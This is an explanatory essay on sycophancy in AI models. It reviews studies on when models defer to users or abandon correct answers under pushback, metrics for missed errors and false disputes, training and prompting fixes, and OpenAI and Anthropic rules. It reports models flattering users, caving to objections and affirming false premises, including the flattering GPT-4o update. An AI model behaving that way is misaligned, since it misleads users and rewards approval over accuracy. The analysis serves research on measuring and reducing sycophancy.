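In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate two behaviours that may have different origins. One is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model they tested did this before any fine-tuning, and the models deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The other is giving up an answer when the user objects. Models without fine-tuning seldom did this after a bare "Are you sure?", but every fine-tuned model did it more often than its original version.

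Yang and colleagues' figures seem to conflict with this, because their unrefined models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. But the rebuttals in their study escalated from simple objections to arguments and citations, which probably explains part of the difference.

Both studies used models far smaller than the leading assistants, and OpenAI's experience suggests that user feedback can still push a large model toward flattery. But if Yang and colleagues are right, fixing only the ratings will leave much of the problem in place. Developers also need to check the example conversations for problems such as replies that open by praising the question or build on a false premise without comment.

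### Why a quota of disagreement fails

A news site can reasonably reserve a tenth of its list for opposing articles, but an assistant should disagree when the evidence warrants it, not with a fixed share of what users say. Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 30 are wrong. The table compares an assistant that disagrees with a random 30% of claims, one that disagrees with 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones, and one that always agrees.

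| Assistant | Wrong claims it corrects, out of 30 | Right claims it disputes, out of 70 | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees at random | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Judges the evidence | 27 | 3 or 4 | 30 or 31 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who counts only disagreements cannot tell the random assistant from the one that judges the evidence. The two disagree about equally often, so both meet a quota of 30%, but 21 of the random assistant's 30 objections are mistaken.

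Two error rates are needed to distinguish an assistant that judges the evidence from one that flatters and one that disagrees at random. The missed-error rate is the share of wrong claims that the assistant leaves uncorrected, and the false-dispute rate is the share of right claims that it disputes. The random assistant misses 70% of errors and disputes 30% of right claims, while the one that judges the evidence misses 10% of errors and disputes 5% of right claims. The flatterer has a false-dispute rate of 0% but a missed-error rate of 100%.

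How often users are wrong also matters. If only 5 of the 100 claims were wrong, the assistant that judges the evidence would correct four or five of them and dispute about five of the 95 that were right. Roughly half of its objections would be mistaken, even though its error rates had not changed. An assistant for doctors asking about their own speciality may therefore need to dispute a much smaller share of right claims than one for beginners.

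The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, M the cost of missing an error and F the cost of disputing a right claim. Speaking up has the lower expected cost when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If objecting to a correct claim is as harmful as missing an error, the assistant should object once the claim is more likely wrong than right. If missing an error is nine times as harmful, as it might be with a dose of medicine, the assistant should speak up once the probability of an error reaches 10%. At that probability, it should suggest checking the dose rather than say the user is wrong.

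Vague answers can make an assistant's rates of missed errors and false disputes look lower than they are. "Experts disagree about running and knees" doesn't openly dispute the user's claim, but it lets a user who is wrong keep a false belief and gives a user who is right a reason to doubt a true one. This is false balance, which means presenting a question as more open than the evidence suggests. To discourage it, a grader can count such an answer as a missed error when the user's claim is wrong and as a false dispute when the claim is right.

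Some questions are open because the evidence is thin or because people want different things. On those questions, the assistant should present both sides without picking one. A test therefore needs to include open questions as well as true and false claims, or training on it will push the assistant to take a side on everything.

### Which signals could replace approval

A developer needs better information than approval to measure these error rates. Companies that run feeds have a similar problem with engagement and have been looking for alternatives for longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises public evidence and a workshop with 18 people, most of them from large platforms.

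Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time on the two platforms fell by 20% and 10% over three months. But platforms can increase retention further by adding measures of quality, though the gain may take time to appear. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. An experiment of a week or two, the usual length for such decisions, would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

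Feeds use quality scores that do not depend on who is viewing an item. Google, for example, pays raters to judge search results by written guidelines. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be expert checks. A developer could have physiotherapists check a random sample of answers about knees and record whether each user's claim was right and whether the assistant disputed it. This would directly measure how often the assistant disputes correct claims and how often it fails to dispute wrong ones. Expert checks are expensive and experts can be wrong, but their judgement does not depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer.

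Platforms also survey people about single posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" They ask a random sample, so the answers do not come only from the most enthusiastic users, and then train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. When Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But the predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Several companies said that surveys helped retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this.

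An assistant could wait a month after correcting the knee belief, then ask whether the answer had turned out to be useful. Some platforms already ask people at the start of a session about their previous one. But users who left in anger would not answer, so delayed ratings would make corrections look more popular than they are. Anyone who still believed the myth would still give a low rating.

The wording of the rating question would also matter. Workshop participants found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. For an assistant, "Would you want a friend with the same question to get this answer?" might produce less biased ratings than "Did you like this answer?", but someone would have to test that.

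Where later outcomes exist, they would be better evidence than any rating. If a user blames a bug on one line of code and the assistant blames another, the developer can change each line and run the program. In health or relationships, outcomes take years and have many causes. Training only on questions with quick outcomes could produce an assistant that is firm about code but sycophantic about everything else. OLMo 3 similarly became more agreeable about opinions while it was learning from checkable answers.

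Developers can also choose raters who disagree with each other. That helps with contested values, but bridging-based ranking can favour a vague answer over a correct one. For factual claims, raters who did not write the question and who look up the evidence before they choose are probably more useful. Their agreement still does not prove that an answer is accurate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that shared working conditions can bias all raters in the same way.

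### Firm without being stubborn

Many tests of sycophancy check whether an assistant abandons a right answer when the user objects. An assistant that never changed its mind would pass them all, but it would also ignore a user who had found a real mistake.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small models gave up a right answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer after seeing a relevant reference note. They then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. Ideally, caving should go down and accepting evidence should go up.

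| Type of question | Caving, after training to resist pressure | Accepting evidence, after the same training | Caving, after training on both | Accepting evidence, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

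On the fact-checking questions, training only against caving made the model much more stubborn. Training on both goals avoided this but made the model cave more on numerical problems. Across the four models and four types of question, training on both goals improved both abilities in nine of 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B, the model that caved least to begin with, caved more on every type of question after training meant to make it firmer.

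All four models also accepted the same note less often when it was presented as the user's claim. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 61% of its wrong answers when the note was neutral and 54% when it came from the user. A model can therefore give in too easily to a user's unsupported suggestion and still accept the user's evidence too rarely.

Ma and colleagues found that caving and self-correction depend on many of the same parts of the network, which may be why changing one disturbs the other. Short answers may strengthen this link. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that the two rise and fall together when a model cannot finish its reasoning, but separate when it has room to reason. Self-correction then becomes the larger effect, so an objection can do more good than harm. For example, if an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, then caves on 10% of those and fixes half of its 20 wrong answers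 after an objection, it loses eight right answers and gains ten.

A falling rate of caving can also be misleading because training that only makes a model more confident will lower the rate without improving the model's judgement. Yao and colleagues explain that an answer changes only if the influence of the user's claim outweighs the model's initial lead for its own answer. If a claim makes the user's answer five times as likely relative to the model's, a model that favoured its own answer by 3 to 1 will switch, while one that favoured it by 10 to 1 will not, although the claim influenced both equally. Batzner and colleagues raise a related problem with the "Are you sure?" test, which does not distinguish sycophancy from an ordinary lack of robustness.

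Developers can also change the instructions a model receives, which takes fewer resources than training. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested this on six models. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. For the knee question, the assistant would consider what it would say to someone who claimed that running strengthens the knees, and check whether the two answers contradicted each other. Leung and Urminsky had people do something similar before a search, which removed about half of the effect of a slanted query.

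The gains from such methods vary by model and language. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a method called English Bridge had the largest effect in five of six tests, cutting sycophancy by 18 to 34 percentage points in those five. Another method reduced it by 13 to 26 points in Qwen but raised it by 3.5 points in one test of Llama. The paper suggests that weaker models' knowledge limits how much such methods can help. Teaching an assistant to stand by its answer about running won't make the answer correct if the assistant doesn't know the evidence.

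Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is 0.41, which equals the gap that the raters created. With this penalty, the assistant would still agree half the time, as it did before training. A developer who wanted fewer missed errors would need a larger penalty.

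The penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false. If a developer applied it to all agreement, it would punish the assistant for telling users they are right, and the false-dispute rate would rise. Li and colleagues instead recommend giving user satisfaction less weight where it conflicts with a proper correction, and rewarding disagreement only when it is warranted. That is the right goal, but it also depends on someone checking the claims.

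### What the companies' own rules say

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes its instructions "don't be sycophantic" and "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reports that a 2025 version tells the assistant to act like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, so a written rule achieves little unless training and tests enforce it.

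The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes examples of the kind of disagreement the company wants (OpenAI, 2025). In one, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges the experience, suggests that people can see patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever said something unrelated, without telling the user flatly that they are wrong. If the user sounds distressed, that reply is no longer enough, and the assistant should offer sympathy and suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust. In another example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The assistant may name the likely cause if it also mentions others and says when to see a doctor, but it breaks the rules if it just announces a diagnosis. The assistant should therefore avoid affirming what the evidence does not support or sounding more certain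 than the evidence allows.

In August 2026 OpenAI revised the document again, clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This applies when a user asks what to take up instead of running, "since running ruins the knees".

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the company to letting users explore and debate ideas on contested subjects "without arbitrary restrictions". An assistant can respect that freedom and still disagree, because it can help someone examine an argument without endorsing it.

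Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states a broader aim, that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It also says that commercial success funds the company's research and gives it influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic therefore has a reason to please users as well as a stated commitment to honesty. How its models respond to a customer who is mistaken but satisfied is a good test of which takes priority.

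OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed the company's rules on 72% of 596 test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts cover everything from conflicting instructions to style, so the scores do not measure sycophancy specifically. An assistant could improve its overall score by following formats better while correcting users no more often. The scenarios are also simple, everyday ones that do not try to trick the model, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. Separate figures for how often a model misses users' errors and how often it disputes correct claims would be more informative. OpenAI has since released newer models that the comparison does not include.

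### Letting users set the level of challenge

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can’t capture every preference". ChatGPT now has settings for style, including warmth and emoji use. There is a good case for adding a setting for how much the assistant challenges the user, since people want different amounts of criticism and may resent it less when they have asked for it.

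Evidence from feeds suggests that few people would use such a setting. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch the controls over their feed, apart from following accounts. One company increased use as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find, but most people still keep the default. Meta's option to hide the number of likes shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when it was on from the start.

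A setting for how much the assistant challenges users would therefore leave most of them with the developer's default. It would also do little to help mistaken users who turned it down. If the developer then treated users' choices as a sign of quality and trained the next model on them, the training would again reward approval.

The formula for when to speak up shows how a setting could reduce minor objections without letting false claims pass. A user who finds interruptions tiresome can reasonably raise F, the penalty for a needless objection, for matters such as word choice or essay structure. The assistant would then not mention minor doubts about them. M should stay high, whatever the setting, where a mistake could injure someone or lose them a lot of money.
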